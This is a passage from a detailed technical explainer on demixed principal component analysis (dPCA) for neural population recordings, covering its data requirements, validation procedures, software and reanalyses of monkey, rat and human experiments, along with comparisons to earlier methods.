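The reconstruction is compared with X, the full average activity, not just the part used as the target. Without noise, the two units have a total variance of 3. The stimulus component recovers 1 (33%), and the context component recovers the other 2 (67%).

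With the noisy decoder (0.4, −0.2), the stimulus component still explains 33% of the total variance, but this figure doesn't show that some of it comes from the context. Each part's contribution can be found by applying the same formula to the stimulus and context parts separately, dividing by the total variance each time. The stimulus contributes about 21 percentage points and the context about 12.

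These percentages don't always add up to what the components explain together. In the noisy example, the context component also explains 67% alone, but the two components together explain 87%, because each contains some of the other's factor. Kobak and colleagues found that the sum was close to the combined percentage in their recordings.

The demixing index measures how well a component separates the factors. It is the largest share of the component's variance that belongs to any one part:

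demixing index = max over φ of ‖dX_φ‖² / ‖dX‖²

Here d is the component's decoder, and X is again the trial-averaged activity. For 0.4s + 0.2c, the variances are 0.16 and 0.04, so the index is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. The decoder without noise has an index of 1. With four parts, the lowest possible index is ¼. In the vibration recordings, the first 15 dPCA components have an average index of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the first 15 principal components.

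The index excludes trial-to-trial noise, so a component could have a perfect index and still be too noisy to use. On single trials, noise makes up half the variance of the component with an index of 0.8. The index also doesn't depend on which part has the largest share. A component fitted to the stimulus would score close to 1 if it followed the context almost exclusively, so the index has to be read alongside the shares of the individual parts.

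## What data does it need, and how are the results checked?

All the calculations so far start from a complete table of averages, with one number for every unit in every condition at every time point. An experiment can fill this table only if it meets four requirements:

- Each factor has a limited set of separate levels, such as six frequencies or two buttons.
- Every combination of levels occurs.
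- Every unit has several trials in every condition.
- A given time point means the same stage of the task in every trial.

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four datasets, two from monkeys doing memory tasks and two from rats choosing between odours. For the monkeys, they kept only neurons with at least five trials in every condition. They had fewer neurons for the rats, so they required only two trials. Two is the minimum because the checks described below set one trial aside and average the rest.

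They also removed eight neurons with mean firing rates above 50 spikes per second. dPCA gives more weight to neurons with large variance, so a few very active neurons can dominate the result.

### Making every combination occur

The choice of factors can itself leave some combinations without data. In the rat experiments, each odour pointed to a water port on the left or right, and the rat got water if it went to the correct one. Treating stimulus, decision and reward as separate factors would give eight combinations, but only four can occur, because stimulus and decision together determine reward. Kobak and colleagues therefore left reward out as a factor, and it appears instead as the interaction between stimulus and decision.

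Sometimes it helps to relabel the conditions. *Basal ganglia output (entopeduncular nucleus) coding of contextual kinematics and reward*, a study of mice, had eight stimuli, with correct and incorrect responses to each. It relabels these 16 conditions by the side of the turn (two levels), the difficulty (four) and whether the response was correct (two).

If a combination is still missing, the simplest remedy is to drop one of the factor levels involved. In one of the rat experiments, the animals almost never made mistakes with pure odours, so the error conditions for those odours were empty. Kobak and colleagues fitted dPCA to the four odour mixtures alone, then used the resulting decoders to plot the correct trials for the pure odours as well.

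The other remedy is to estimate the missing averages. Kobak and colleagues suggest fitting a simple model to each neuron at each time point, such as

x = α + βs + γd + noise

and using its predictions to fill the gaps. This model has no interaction term, so it assumes that the effects of stimulus and decision add up. For the unit that fired at 9, 5, 3 and 3 spikes per second in conditions A1, A2, B1 and B2, suppose B2 is missing. The model predicts 5 + 3 − 9 = −1 for B2, which is impossible for a firing rate. The filled table then gives a stimulus effect of ±3 instead of ±2, a decision effect of ±2 instead of ±1, and no interaction at all.

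Continuous factors, such as running speed, raise a similar problem because hardly any value occurs twice. The researcher can group the values into bins, but differences within a bin count as noise, and narrow bins may contain too few trials. Fitting a model of each neuron's response avoids binning but requires assuming how the response varies with the factor.

### Unequal trial counts

Trial counts are rarely equal, because the experimenter can't control what an animal decides. Suppose unit 1 follows only factor A and unit 2 follows only factor B.

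| A | B | Trials | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 100 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 10 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 10 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 100 | −1 | −1 |

The units match in 200 trials and differ in 20, so their correlation is (200 − 20)/220 = 0.82, although neither responds to the other's factor. Kobak and colleagues' simulation used the same trial counts with added noise and reached a correlation of 0.8.

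The false correlation also distorts the marginalizations. Averaging unit 2 over all trials with A = +1 gives (100 − 10)/110 = 0.82, so the A part of the activity wrongly shows unit 2 responding to A. Rebalancing fixes this by weighting the conditions equally, which makes the average (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

The decoder formula also contains the noise covariance, C_noise, and pooling all the trials to compute it would let the common conditions dominate here too. Kobak and colleagues instead compute it separately for each condition and time point, then take the unweighted average. If the noise variance were 4 in the common conditions and 1 in the rare ones, pooling would give 3.7, while averaging would give 2.5. The difference was minor in their own recordings.

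But rebalancing can't make up for missing trials. An average of 10 trials has ten times the noise variance of an average of 100, and rebalancing gives both the same weight, so the smallest trial count in the table matters more than the total.

### Units recorded on different days

Like the vibration recordings, the other three datasets combine neurons from many sessions, so no real trial contains them all. Researchers therefore build pseudo-trials. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes building each one by picking a random trial of the chosen condition for each neuron and combining the picked values into one list. The study used 100 pseudo-trials per condition, built from neurons with at least five real trials. These are not 100 independent samples, because they reuse the same few recordings of each neuron.

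Pseudo-trials preserve each unit's average and noise variance, but lose the noise correlations between units. Suppose two units each have a noise variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.5. In real trials, the noise variance is 1 for the difference between the units and 3 for their sum. In pseudo-trials, both are 2. A component can therefore look noisier or cleaner than it would in real trials, depending on its weights.

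For the same reason, Kobak and colleagues could estimate only the diagonal of C_noise, which holds each neuron's noise variance, and they set the other entries to zero. Simultaneous recordings don't have this limitation.

### Trials of different lengths

The rats chose how long to sniff each odour, up to one second. Half a second into a trial, one rat might still be sniffing while another was already heading for the water, so averaging the raw recordings would mix different stages of the task.

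Kobak and colleagues used time-warping to align events that happened at different times in different trials. They marked five events in each trial: entering the odour port, leaving it, entering the water port, receiving the reward, and leaving the water port. They set the first event to time zero, found the median time of each of the others, and stretched or compressed the firing rate between neighbouring events so that every event fell on its median time. For example, if the median sniff lasts 0.4 seconds, a 0.3-second sniff is stretched to 0.4 seconds. Error trials have no reward, so the researchers placed the missing reward event at the shortest waiting time the experiment allowed.

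Stretching can move a response away from its true time. A neuron that always fires 90 milliseconds after the odour arrives would appear to fire at 120 milliseconds in the stretched trial. As a check, Kobak and colleagues took only the 450 milliseconds on either side of each event, joined these pieces without stretching them, and found similar components. In *Reduced neural representation of arm/hand actions in the medial posterior parietal cortex*, Bosco, Breveglieri and colleagues (2019) used the simpler method for monkeys that grasped objects. They aligned the activity on two events, the lighting of the object and the start of the movement, and left a break between them.

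### How many units and trials?

Kobak and colleagues needed at least about 100 neurons for satisfactory demixing. This is a rule of thumb from their four datasets, and they expected the number to rise with more factors.

Bosco and colleagues tested the figure on three tasks by repeating the analysis with fewer neurons and measuring how long the relevant factor remained decodable. When monkeys reached for one of three targets, 100 of the 149 neurons gave about the same decoding period as the full set. For two orientations of a handle, 100 of 262 gave slightly shorter periods. For five objects that required different grips, subsets of 100 and 200 gave clearly shorter periods than the full 317, and the researchers concluded that they needed every neuron. They suggest that this was because the task had more "task parameters", but all three tasks had two factors and differed in the number of levels.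 Because only 317 neurons were available, it is unknown whether more would have lengthened the periods further.

Adding factors makes the analysis more demanding than adding levels does, because each new factor doubles the number of parts to separate. The table excludes time from the number of factors, combines each part with its time interaction as before, and assumes three levels per factor and five trials per condition.

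| Factors | Parts to separate | Of these, interactions | Conditions | Trials per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 45 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 27 | 135 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 81 | 405 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 | 243 | 1,215 |

Every part needs its own directions in the space of units. Kobak and colleagues' approximation worked well with ten directions per part. At that number, 100 units have room for at most ten parts, and a fourth factor would create more parts than that. For studies with many factors, they recommend ordinary regression on single neurons.

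It also helps to know how much of the averaged activity is noise. Kobak and colleagues estimate this by dividing each neuron's noise variance by its average number of trials per condition. If a neuron has a noise variance of 20 and five trials per condition, noise contributes a variance of about 4 to its averages. If the total variance of those averages is 10, 40% of it is noise, and the components should not be expected to explain that part.

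### Choosing the ridge penalty

Kobak and colleagues choose the ridge penalty λ by cross-validation, which means judging each candidate on data that the fit has not used:

1. For every neuron, set aside one random trial in each condition. Together these make one test pseudo-trial per condition, X_test.
2. Average the remaining trials to get X_train, and estimate the noise from them.
3. Fit dPCA to X_train for a range of penalties, from λ = 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, with ten components for each part.
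4. Apply the decoders and encoders to X_test, and measure how well the result predicts each part of the training averages.
5. Repeat with ten different random splits, average the errors, and keep the λ with the smallest.

The error in step 4 is

L_CV(λ) = Σ_φ ‖X_train,φ − F_φ D_φ X_test‖² / ‖X_train‖²

Predicting the training data from the test data shows whether the decoders still work on activity they were not fitted to. It also matches how dPCA works, since the method always reconstructs averages from noisier activity. Predicting the test data instead gave similar results.

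The best penalty strength, λ, was between 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ in all four datasets, and it worked barely better than no penalty. Kobak and colleagues attribute this to their diagonal noise matrix, which already keeps the inverse stable. They warn that the penalty may matter more for simultaneous recordings.

### Testing components against chance

dPCA finds a "stimulus component" even in random data, so the next check tests whether a component can be used to identify the stimulus in trials left out of the fit. Kobak and colleagues again set aside one trial per neuron and condition, and fit dPCA to the rest. At each time point, they compute the component's average value for each stimulus, then assign each test trial to the stimulus with the nearest average. They do this for 100 random splits and average the accuracy. They use decision components to classify the decision, and interaction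 components to classify the full condition.

To measure the accuracy expected by chance, they shuffle each neuron's trials among the conditions, keeping the number in each condition the same, and repeat the whole procedure. They do this 100 times, which requires 10,000 fits and takes about eight hours on a six-core desktop computer for each of the larger datasets. A component counts as significant only where its accuracy on the unshuffled data is higher than in all 100 shuffles for at least ten time bins in a row (a tenth of a second).

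The ten-bin rule is needed because the test runs at so many time points. A component with no information has about a 1% chance of beating all 100 shuffles in any one bin, so about five of the 501 bins in the vibration task would pass by luck. The rule is less strict than it sounds, because bins that pass by luck tend to be next to each other. Kobak and colleagues smooth the spikes over about 50 milliseconds, so if spikes arrive independently, the noise in neighbouring bins has a correlation of about 0.99.

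Passing the test doesn't prove that a component is demixed. The vibration task has 12 conditions, so a random guess is right one time in 12. An "interaction component" that followed only the decision would be right about one time in six, so it could easily pass. The test result needs to be read together with the share of the component's variance that comes from each part.

### The software

The public code, *dPCA*, comes in Matlab and Python versions under the MIT licence. The Python version takes an array of trial averages, with units along the first dimension, and time and the factors along the others. To choose a penalty or test significance, it also needs the single trials.

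notebook.community's *dPCA demo* runs the Python code on 100 simulated neurons, with six stimuli, 250 time points and ten trials per stimulus. Its settings are quicker and weaker than those of the 2016 paper. It uses three splits to choose the penalty, where the paper used ten, and only ten shuffles for the significance test, which raises the chance of a lucky bin from about 1% to 9%. It also treats the steady stimulus part and its interaction with time as separate parts, so users who want the grouping described earlier have to request it.

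The code is still available but hardly maintained. The last change was in June 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. The *dPCA* Python package is still at version 1.0.5, which was more than five years old in early 2026, and its instructions list Python 2.7 and 3.4 as the tested versions. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / machenslab/dPCA issues and pull requests* lists nine open issues. One user asks whether to rebalance, and another reports an error after following the instructions for marking missing trials in unbalanced data. These aren't confirmed bugs, but most real recordings are unbalanced, so it is worth testing this case first.

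jonpedros's *py-dPCA* is an independent copy that describes itself as "bug-fixed". Its installation instructions still give the command for the original package, so anyone who wants the fixes should install from the copy's own files. Kobak and colleagues have also published their four datasets and analysis scripts, which makes it possible to check an installation against their published components.

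### A procedure to follow

1. Choose the factors, then count each unit's trials in every condition. Merge or drop levels until no condition is empty, and remove units with too few trials.
2. Align the trials on the events that matter, with time-warping if their lengths differ.
3. Average the trials within each condition, subtract each unit's mean, and compute the rebalanced noise covariance.
4. Run ordinary PCA on the averages, to see how much variance the same number of components could capture without demixing.
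5. Choose λ by cross-validation, then fit dPCA to all the data.
6. For each component, record the explained variance and the share that comes from each part.
7. Run the significance test with 100 splits and 100 shuffles.
8. Repeat the fit with some of the data left out, and distrust any component that changes much. Kobak and colleagues did this with a rat whose recordings were in both odour datasets, and their results held up when they removed it from either one.

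## What has it shown in brain recordings?

Kobak and colleagues applied dPCA to recordings from four published experiments. The original studies had already worked out what the neurons respond to, so the reanalyses mainly tested whether dPCA would find the same signals. All the main earlier findings showed up in its components. The newer results came from comparing the four experiments with one another.

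| Experiment | Animals and area | Neurons | Conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration discrimination | 2 monkeys, prefrontal cortex | 832 | 12 | Stimulus and decision separate almost completely |
| Visuospatial memory | 2 monkeys, prefrontal cortex | 956 | 10 | Decision components tell match from non-match on 75% of single trials |
| Odour discrimination | 5 rats, orbitofrontal cortex | 437 | 4 | Reward is the largest signal that differs between conditions |
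| Odour categorization | 3 rats, orbitofrontal cortex | 214 | 8 | One component follows the rat's confidence |

### Two memory tasks in monkeys

In the vibration task, the three largest components are nearly identical in all 12 conditions and include activity that climbs during the delay. The first stimulus component keeps the six frequencies apart throughout the three-second delay, when nothing is touching the monkey's finger, so the population holds a memory of the first vibration. Plotting the second stimulus component against the first shows the pattern of the six frequencies rotating during the delay, which a single average or regression axis would miss. The directions that separate the frequencies during the first vibration therefore differ from those that separate them during the second, although the two sets are far from perpendicular.

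The average neuron has a demixing index of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for the principal components and 0.98 for dPCA's components. A value so close to 1 means that fixed weights can separate the stimulus from the decision almost completely in the averaged activity.

The visuospatial task tests memory for positions. A square appeared for half a second at one of eight positions around the centre of a screen. After a delay of 1.5 seconds, a second square appeared at the same position (a match) or the opposite one (a non-match). After another delay, the monkey reported a match by looking at a green target or a non-match by looking at a blue one. As in the vibration task, the analysis covers only correct trials.

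Different neurons prefer different positions, so Kobak and colleagues relabelled the positions separately for each neuron, by their angle from the position where that neuron fired most. This reduced eight positions to five. The relabelling also adds slightly to the stimulus part, because even a neuron with no preference will have fired most at some position by chance.

The first two decision components distinguish matches from non-matches while the second square is on the screen and during the delay that follows. Used as fixed readouts, they classify 75% of held-out pseudo-trials correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This is about as good as the best result previously reported for these data, so the components lose little of the match signal, even though dPCA was not designed to maximize classification accuracy. The task also produced strong interaction components, but these turned out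 to be stimulus signals rather than true interactions.

The experimenters had also recorded from the prefrontal cortex before training, when the monkeys saw the same squares but had nothing to decide. In those recordings, dPCA found similar first stimulus and interaction components but no decision or memory components. This is a useful control because both sets of recordings had match and non-match labels, so the labels alone did not produce the decision signal seen after training. Kobak and colleagues report this result without showing the data.

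### Reward and confidence in rats

The orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, responds strongly to reward. In both odour experiments, reward appears as the interaction between stimulus and decision. In the discrimination experiment, the interaction components are by far the largest of the components that differ between conditions.

The decision components are the next largest. They may reflect where the rat is or which way it is moving, since each decision sends it to a different place. The stimulus components are smaller, but the odour can still be decoded from them on error trials, so the population can represent the odour correctly even as the rat heads for the wrong port.

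The first interaction component already separates rewarded from unrewarded trials while the rat waits at the water port, before any reward could have arrived. The rat has no outside sign yet that it chose correctly, so the difference probably comes from its own estimate of whether it did. The categorization experiment allows a closer look at this. The rat smelled mixtures of two odours and had to choose the side that went with the stronger one, and it waited longer for the reward, up to two seconds.

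On correct trials in this experiment, the second interaction component's value during the wait is highest for the hardest mixtures, those closest to equal parts, and falls as the mixtures get easier. On error trials the pattern reverses.

This is how uncertainty should behave if the rat gets a noisy impression of the mixture and chooses according to which side of the 50% boundary that impression falls on. The rat should be less certain when the impression is closer to the boundary. With an easy mixture, most correct choices come from impressions far from the boundary. An error requires a large misjudgement, which usually puts the impression only just across the boundary. The rat should therefore be most certain after a correct choice on an easy mixture, and least certain after an error on one. The original experimenters had predicted the same pattern, and Kobak and colleagues conclude that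 the component reflects the rat's uncertainty or confidence about its choice.

Half of this agreement, however, follows from how an interaction is defined. An interaction averages to zero over the decisions for each stimulus, so with only two decisions, a well-demixed interaction component must take opposite values on correct and error trials with the same mixture. If the curve for correct trials is an upside-down U, the curve for errors will be a U regardless of how the neurons respond. The definition doesn't require a difference between easy and hard mixtures on correct trials, so that difference is the real evidence. The result also comes from the same recordings as the original claim about confidence, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

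### What the four experiments have in common

In all four datasets, the condition-independent part is the largest, accounting for 65% to 90% of the signal variance (the variance left after subtracting the estimated noise). This may be surprising, because the usual analyses neither plot nor measure this part. Kobak and colleagues attribute some of it to a general rise in firing at certain stages of the task, such as when a stimulus appears. They suggest more tentatively that breathing, pupil size, body movements and motivation may contribute.

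The size of this share depends heavily on the period analyzed. Suppose a unit fires at 10 spikes per second in the first half of a trial and 30 in the second, and that stimulus A adds 5 to either rate while stimulus B subtracts 5. Over the whole trial, time contributes a variance of 100 and the stimulus 25, so 80% of the variance is condition-independent. In the second half alone, the rate depends only on the stimulus, so the condition-independent share is zero. The range of 65–90% therefore describes whole trials, with all their events, and doesn't mean that the task has little effect on the neurons' firing.

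Across the datasets, most pairs of encoder axes that belong to different parts of the activity are also close to perpendicular. Counting the first 15 axes in each dataset, 38 of the 277 such pairs (14%) are not. The proportion is similar without the condition-independent axes (8 of 53 pairs).

Two random directions in a space with hundreds of axes are almost always close to perpendicular, so the near-perpendicular pairs don't imply that the brain arranges them specially. Kobak and colleagues therefore count a pair as non-perpendicular only if its angle would be very unlikely for random directions (p < 0.001) and a second test shows that a few extreme neurons aren't responsible. The first test requires an angle below about 83 degrees with 832 neurons, and below about 77 degrees with 214. Most of the pairs look as they would if each signal were spread over the neurons at random.

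The 38 exceptions are more informative, because chance would produce fewer than one. In these pairs, the neurons that carry one signal also tend to carry the other.

The third common feature is that the neurons do not fall into separate cell types. For every component, the distribution of encoder weights has a single peak around zero, with no distinct group of neurons carrying the component especially strongly. Kobak and colleagues also searched for clusters of neurons using each neuron's weights on all 15 components. One algorithm found a single cluster in every dataset, and a different clustering method gave similar results.

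This supports the view that each prefrontal neuron is something like a random mixture of the same signals. If so, averaging the "stimulus neurons" would mean choosing a cutoff within a continuous population. But a search among a few hundred neurons could miss a small group, and the mouse study *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* found groups.

Researchers can also divide neurons into groups whether or not natural groups exist. In *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain*, Imani, Radkani and colleagues (2023) used dPCA to group about 30,000 neurons recorded from 42 brain areas. They measured how well the stimulus and decision components could reconstruct each neuron's activity, and used these scores to sort the neurons into stimulus, decision and interaction groups. They kept only the decision group for the rest of the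 study. Their algorithm, fuzzy C-means, divides data into however many clusters the user requests, so it would return groups even if the scores varied continuously. The grouping is good enough for choosing which neurons to study, but it isn't evidence that the neurons form distinct groups.

### Emotion and memory in people

Later studies have used dPCA on very different tasks. Fetterhoff, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal population representation of human emotional memory*, applied it to recordings from neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala and neighbouring entorhinal cortex of five epilepsy patients. The patients looked at 120 pictures, a third of them unpleasant, and took a recognition test the next day.

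For the first session, the factors were whether a picture was emotional or neutral and whether the patient later remembered it. The condition-independent share was 41%, well below the range in the animal experiments, and emotion accounted for 25%. These are shares of what the first 15 components explain, so they aren't exactly comparable with the earlier figures. The 258 neurons also had an interaction component, which was briefly significant around the moment the picture disappeared.

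Tests on single neurons had found an interaction between emotion and memory in only sixteen neurons, no more than expected by chance. dPCA may have detected an effect spread too thinly across the neurons for separate tests to find. The significance test can't confirm this alone, but a separate model of firing rates across all the neurons also showed a narrowly significant interaction (p = 0.044).

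In the recognition test, the memory factor had three levels: old pictures that the patient remembered, old pictures that the patient mistook for new, and new pictures that the patient correctly identified as new. The memory component separated the remembered pictures from the other two kinds, which overlapped. It seems to track whether the patient remembers a picture rather than whether the patient has seen it before. The labels given to dPCA did not specify which levels should lie close together, so the overlap reflects the neurons' activity. However, the result comes from only five patients.

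### Which task is the monkey doing?

A factor can stay the same from one trial to the next. Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, asked whether the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in attention and eye movements, represents the task an animal is doing. Two macaques did three tasks in each of 12 sessions. In two of the tasks, a cue told the monkey which corner of the screen to watch, and the monkey released a bar when that corner brightened. The cue appeared at the corner in one task and near the centre in the other. In the third task, the monkey had to remember a position and then move its eyes to it.

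The researchers recorded from 48 contacts per session, 24 on each side of the brain. A contact picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, and dPCA treated each contact as one unit.

The first analysis covered the 200 milliseconds before the cue, when the monkey didn't yet know which position would matter. The task accounted for 90% of the variance. The largest component separated the memory task from the two attention tasks and correctly identified 80% of the memory trials. The second component separated the attention tasks from each other.

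In the half-second before the target appeared, the position accounted for 52% of the variance, the task for 26% and their interaction for 20%. The condition-independent part accounted for only 2%, compared with at least 65% in the four experiments of 2016. The short window probably explains much of this difference, as it did for the invented unit. Mouille and colleagues also subtracted each trial's baseline activity, which removes some of what all conditions share.

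They describe the task signal as two-dimensional, and take the 88-degree angle between its two axes as a sign that the axes carry independent information. Both results come largely from the method. The averages for three tasks are three points, and three points always lie in a plane, so two components are enough to describe them at any one moment. dPCA also makes the encoder axes of a single factor exactly perpendicular (the 88-degree figure presumably refers to the decoders). The method didn't determine which tasks lie close together, and the two attention tasks were more similar to each other than to the memory task.

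The angle between axes of different factors is more informative. During the delay, the main position axis was about 82 degrees from the first task axis and 90 degrees from the second. Mouille and colleagues consider both angles consistent with perpendicular axes. In single sessions, however, the angle between the main position axis and the first task axis averaged only 74 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 48 contacts are typically within about 8 degrees of perpendicular, so the task and position signals probably overlap somewhat.

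The task components are harder to interpret because the tasks differed in several ways. The attention tasks required a hand movement and the memory task an eye movement. Markers stayed on the screen only during the attention tasks. The memory task also came last in every session, because the monkeys refused to go back to the attention tasks after it. The researchers found no difference between the first and second tasks of a session along the main task axis, which makes a steady drift unlikely but doesn't rule out effects specific to the end of a session, such as tiredness.

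The baseline, which ran from 500 to 200 milliseconds before the cue, is another possible problem. In the memory task the cue came 500 milliseconds after the monkey fixed its eyes on the central cross, so the baseline began as soon as its gaze had settled. In the attention tasks the cue came 700 to 1,900 milliseconds after fixation began, so the baseline started later. Subtracting the baseline also removes any task signal that stays constant from then until the cue. The remaining signal is a change in the last moments before the cue, and some of it may reflect how long the monkey had been waiting.

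### Goals in a maze

The rat study *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) avoids the problem of order with a better design. Rats ran back and forth along a two-metre track with ten water wells and got water at three of them, one at each end and one in the middle. The middle goal moved to a different well for the second block of trials and moved back for the third. A signal that drifted over time would differ most between the first and third blocks, while a signal for the goals should be similar in those two blocks because the goals were the same.

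The researchers recorded from the hippocampal area CA1, where many neurons fire when the animal is in particular places, and from two areas that might supply CA1 with information about goals. These were the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the medial prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. The table gives the variance explained by the block component and the two position components, then the distance between blocks along the block axis (in arbitrary units).

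| Area | Neurons (rats) | Variance, block | Variance, position | Different goals (blocks 1 and 2) | Same goals (blocks 1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA1 | 1,861 (9) | 4.9% | 40.1% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 708 (3) | 7.2% | 56.5% | 4.64 | 1.82 |
| Nucleus reuniens | 503 (3) | 19.6% | 30.1% | 8.61 | 4.67 |

In all three areas, blocks with different goals are further apart than blocks with the same goals. But the fitting method favours this result, because the researchers pooled blocks 1 and 3 and contrasted them with block 2, so dPCA looked for an axis that separates those two groups. Better evidence comes from a classifier that doesn't use dPCA. It recognised the goal pattern in short stretches of activity with 71–75% accuracy, significantly better than in a control test where the researchers cut a single block into three segments and labelled them as if the goal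 had changed and changed back.

A factor can explain more variance in one brain area than in another and still be encoded less precisely there. Position accounts for more variance in the prefrontal cortex than in CA1, yet reading the rat's location from the prefrontal position components gives an average error of 38 centimetres, much larger than in CA1. The position part of the activity includes anything that changes consistently along the track, such as speed or closeness to a reward, which may not identify an exact place.

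dPCA's block and position axes were already close to perpendicular in CA1. The researchers still made them exactly perpendicular, and used the adjusted axes both for their plots and for decoding. On these axes, the position components carried almost no information about the goals. The researchers conclude that CA1 keeps place and goal in largely perpendicular subspaces.

The adjustment forces the right angles in the plots, so they aren't evidence of a perpendicular code. The decoding scores were also computed with the adjusted axes, and as the two-unit example showed, this kind of adjustment can mix another factor back into a clean readout. The change was probably small, because the original axes were already nearly perpendicular. The angles before the adjustment are evidence for a perpendicular code, but weak evidence by themselves. A CA1 session had about 207 neurons, and random axes in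 a space with that many dimensions are typically within about 4 degrees of perpendicular. The researchers reached the same conclusion by applying a classification method directly to the full activity, but they also subtracted the goal axis from the position axes in that analysis.

The strongest evidence that the goal signal is separate from the position signal comes from four rats in which the researchers used pulses of light to silence neurons in the nucleus reuniens while recording from CA1. Blocks with different goals were farther apart than blocks with the same goals, and silencing reduced this difference from 2.81 to 1.64. Silencing did not affect the position components, whose decoding error was about 23 centimetres with or without it. Pooling the blocks can't explain these results, because the researchers fitted dPCA in the same way with and without the light. The rats' accuracy on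 the task did not change significantly. It was 89.5% without silencing and 86.5% with it.

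## How does it differ from earlier and related methods?

Christian Machens is an author of all four versions of the method. The three earlier versions required all axes to be perpendicular and used each axis as both decoder and encoder. The present version doesn't require perpendicular axes, and most of its advantages over the earlier versions follow from this change.

### The earlier versions

Machens, Romo and Brody published the first version, the difference of covariances, in 2010. As Kobak and colleagues describe it, the method handles exactly two factors, such as stimulus and time. It averages over each factor to isolate the other, computes a covariance matrix for each result, and subtracts one from the other:

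S = C_s − C_t

The eigenvectors of S with the largest positive eigenvalues are directions in which the stimulus causes much more variance than time does, while those with the most negative eigenvalues are directions in which time causes much more variance than the stimulus.

The invented pair of units with responses 2s + d and s + 2d shows the weakness of this approach. With the decision in place of time, the difference is

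[[4, 2], [2, 1]] − [[1, 2], [2, 4]] = [[3, 0], [0, −3]]

Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the "stimulus axis" is unit 1 and the "decision axis" is unit 2, each of which mixes the two factors. Because S is symmetric, its eigenvectors are perpendicular, and no perpendicular pair of axes can isolate both factors here. For example, the weights (2, −1) read out only the stimulus, but the perpendicular axis, (1, 2), reads out 4s + 5d.

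*Demixing Population Activity in Higher Cortical Areas* (Machens, 2010) extended the idea to more than two factors. The extension assigns each of a set of perpendicular axes to a factor and chooses the axes to maximize the total variance they capture from their own factors. With two factors, it gives the same result as the difference of covariances. Machens demonstrated the method on simulated responses. It ignored interactions, and the group later told the reviewers of the 2016 paper that this made it unattractive for real data. In the rat experiments, for example, it would have averaged away the reward signal.

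Brendel and colleagues added the interactions in 2011 and gave the method its name. They started from PCA's objective, the variance along an axis, and added a penalty for mixing. For a given axis, let x be the list of standard deviations that the different parts of the activity contribute. The score to maximize is

L = ‖x‖₂² (‖x‖₂ / ‖x‖₁)^λ

Here ‖x‖₂² is the total variance along the axis and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the standard deviations. The ratio in the brackets is 1 if all the variance comes from one part and smaller if several parts contribute. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary PCA.

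For the same two units, the first PCA axis has a variance of 9, half from each factor, so its ratio is 0.71. The clean stimulus axis has a ratio of 1 but a variance of only 1.8. At λ = 4, the PCA axis still scores higher, at 2.25 to 1.8. At λ = 5, its score falls to about 1.6, below the clean axis's 1.8. Which axis scores higher therefore depends on λ, which the data do not determine.

For fitting, Brendel and colleagues replaced this score with a probabilistic model that assumes each component gets its variance from just one part. The model keeps the axes perpendicular, and the fitting alternates between estimating the components and estimating the axes until they stop changing.

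### Why the axes no longer have to be perpendicular

Kobak and colleagues told the reviewers that they had regarded the 2011 version as finished and had only meant to try it on more recordings. It demixed the other recordings less well than the vibration data, and they traced the problem to the perpendicular axes.

They then ran both versions on all four datasets. The components looked similar, and the first 15 captured nearly the same variance. In the vibration recordings, the average demixing index rose from 0.95 to 0.98, so the share of variance from outside a component's main part fell from 5% to 2%. The improvement was statistically significant in every dataset. The visuospatial memory task gives stronger evidence, because the 2011 version missed the decision components there altogether.

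Dropping the rule also made an exact solution possible, so there is no risk that an iterative search will stop at a poor one.

The reviewers were divided over how much of this was new. One asked whether it was "just the journal-length writeup of the NIPS paper" from 2011. Another said that the different methods gave rather similar results, and that the new idea was essentially reduced-rank regression, which already existed. Kobak and colleagues agreed about the regression and called the simplicity a strength. They also conceded that the differences between methods on real data, though consistent, were "not enormous".

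dPCA mostly confirms what the original studies had found. Its claimed advantage is that it takes less work than older techniques, not that it makes discoveries they would miss. With those techniques, the researcher has to decide which periods and factors to examine, while dPCA shows nearly everything on one page. It is also said to keep activity that other analyses leave out and to make experiments from different laboratories comparable. The four reanalyses support these claims.

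### PCA on the averages

A simpler alternative is to run ordinary PCA separately on each part of the activity. The resulting axes are close to dPCA's encoders. Kobak and colleagues describe two ways of using these axes, but neither gives a clean readout.

Projecting the stimulus part onto its own axes shows the averages without mixing, but this can't be done for a new trial whose stimulus is unknown. Projecting the full activity onto the same axes works on new trials, but the result is mixed again, as in the readout 5s + 4d.

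The pseudo-inverse of all the axes together gives decoders close to dPCA's, but the two can differ when the units are noisy, because the pseudo-inverse uses only the directions of the axes. For two units with activities s + c and c, it gives the stimulus decoder (1, −1) regardless of the noise, while dPCA adjusts the weights to limit the noise in the decoder's output.

### Linear discriminant analysis

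Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a standard classification method. It finds the weighted sums that best separate labelled groups, relative to the spread within each group. The usual form allows only one label per data point, so Kobak and colleagues apply it to one part of the activity at a time and count all the other parts, along with the noise, as spread within the groups. They call this factorial LDA.

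With balanced groups, LDA can also be written as a reduced-rank regression, and the only difference from dPCA is then the target:

LDA: ‖G_φ − FDX‖²

dPCA: ‖X_φ − FDX‖²

G_φ has one row for each level of the factor, with a 1 for every data point at that level and a 0 for every other data point. LDA thus reconstructs the label of each data point, while dPCA reconstructs the average activity for that label. If two stimuli evoke almost the same activity, their targets are almost the same in dPCA, but in LDA they are as different as those of any other two stimuli.

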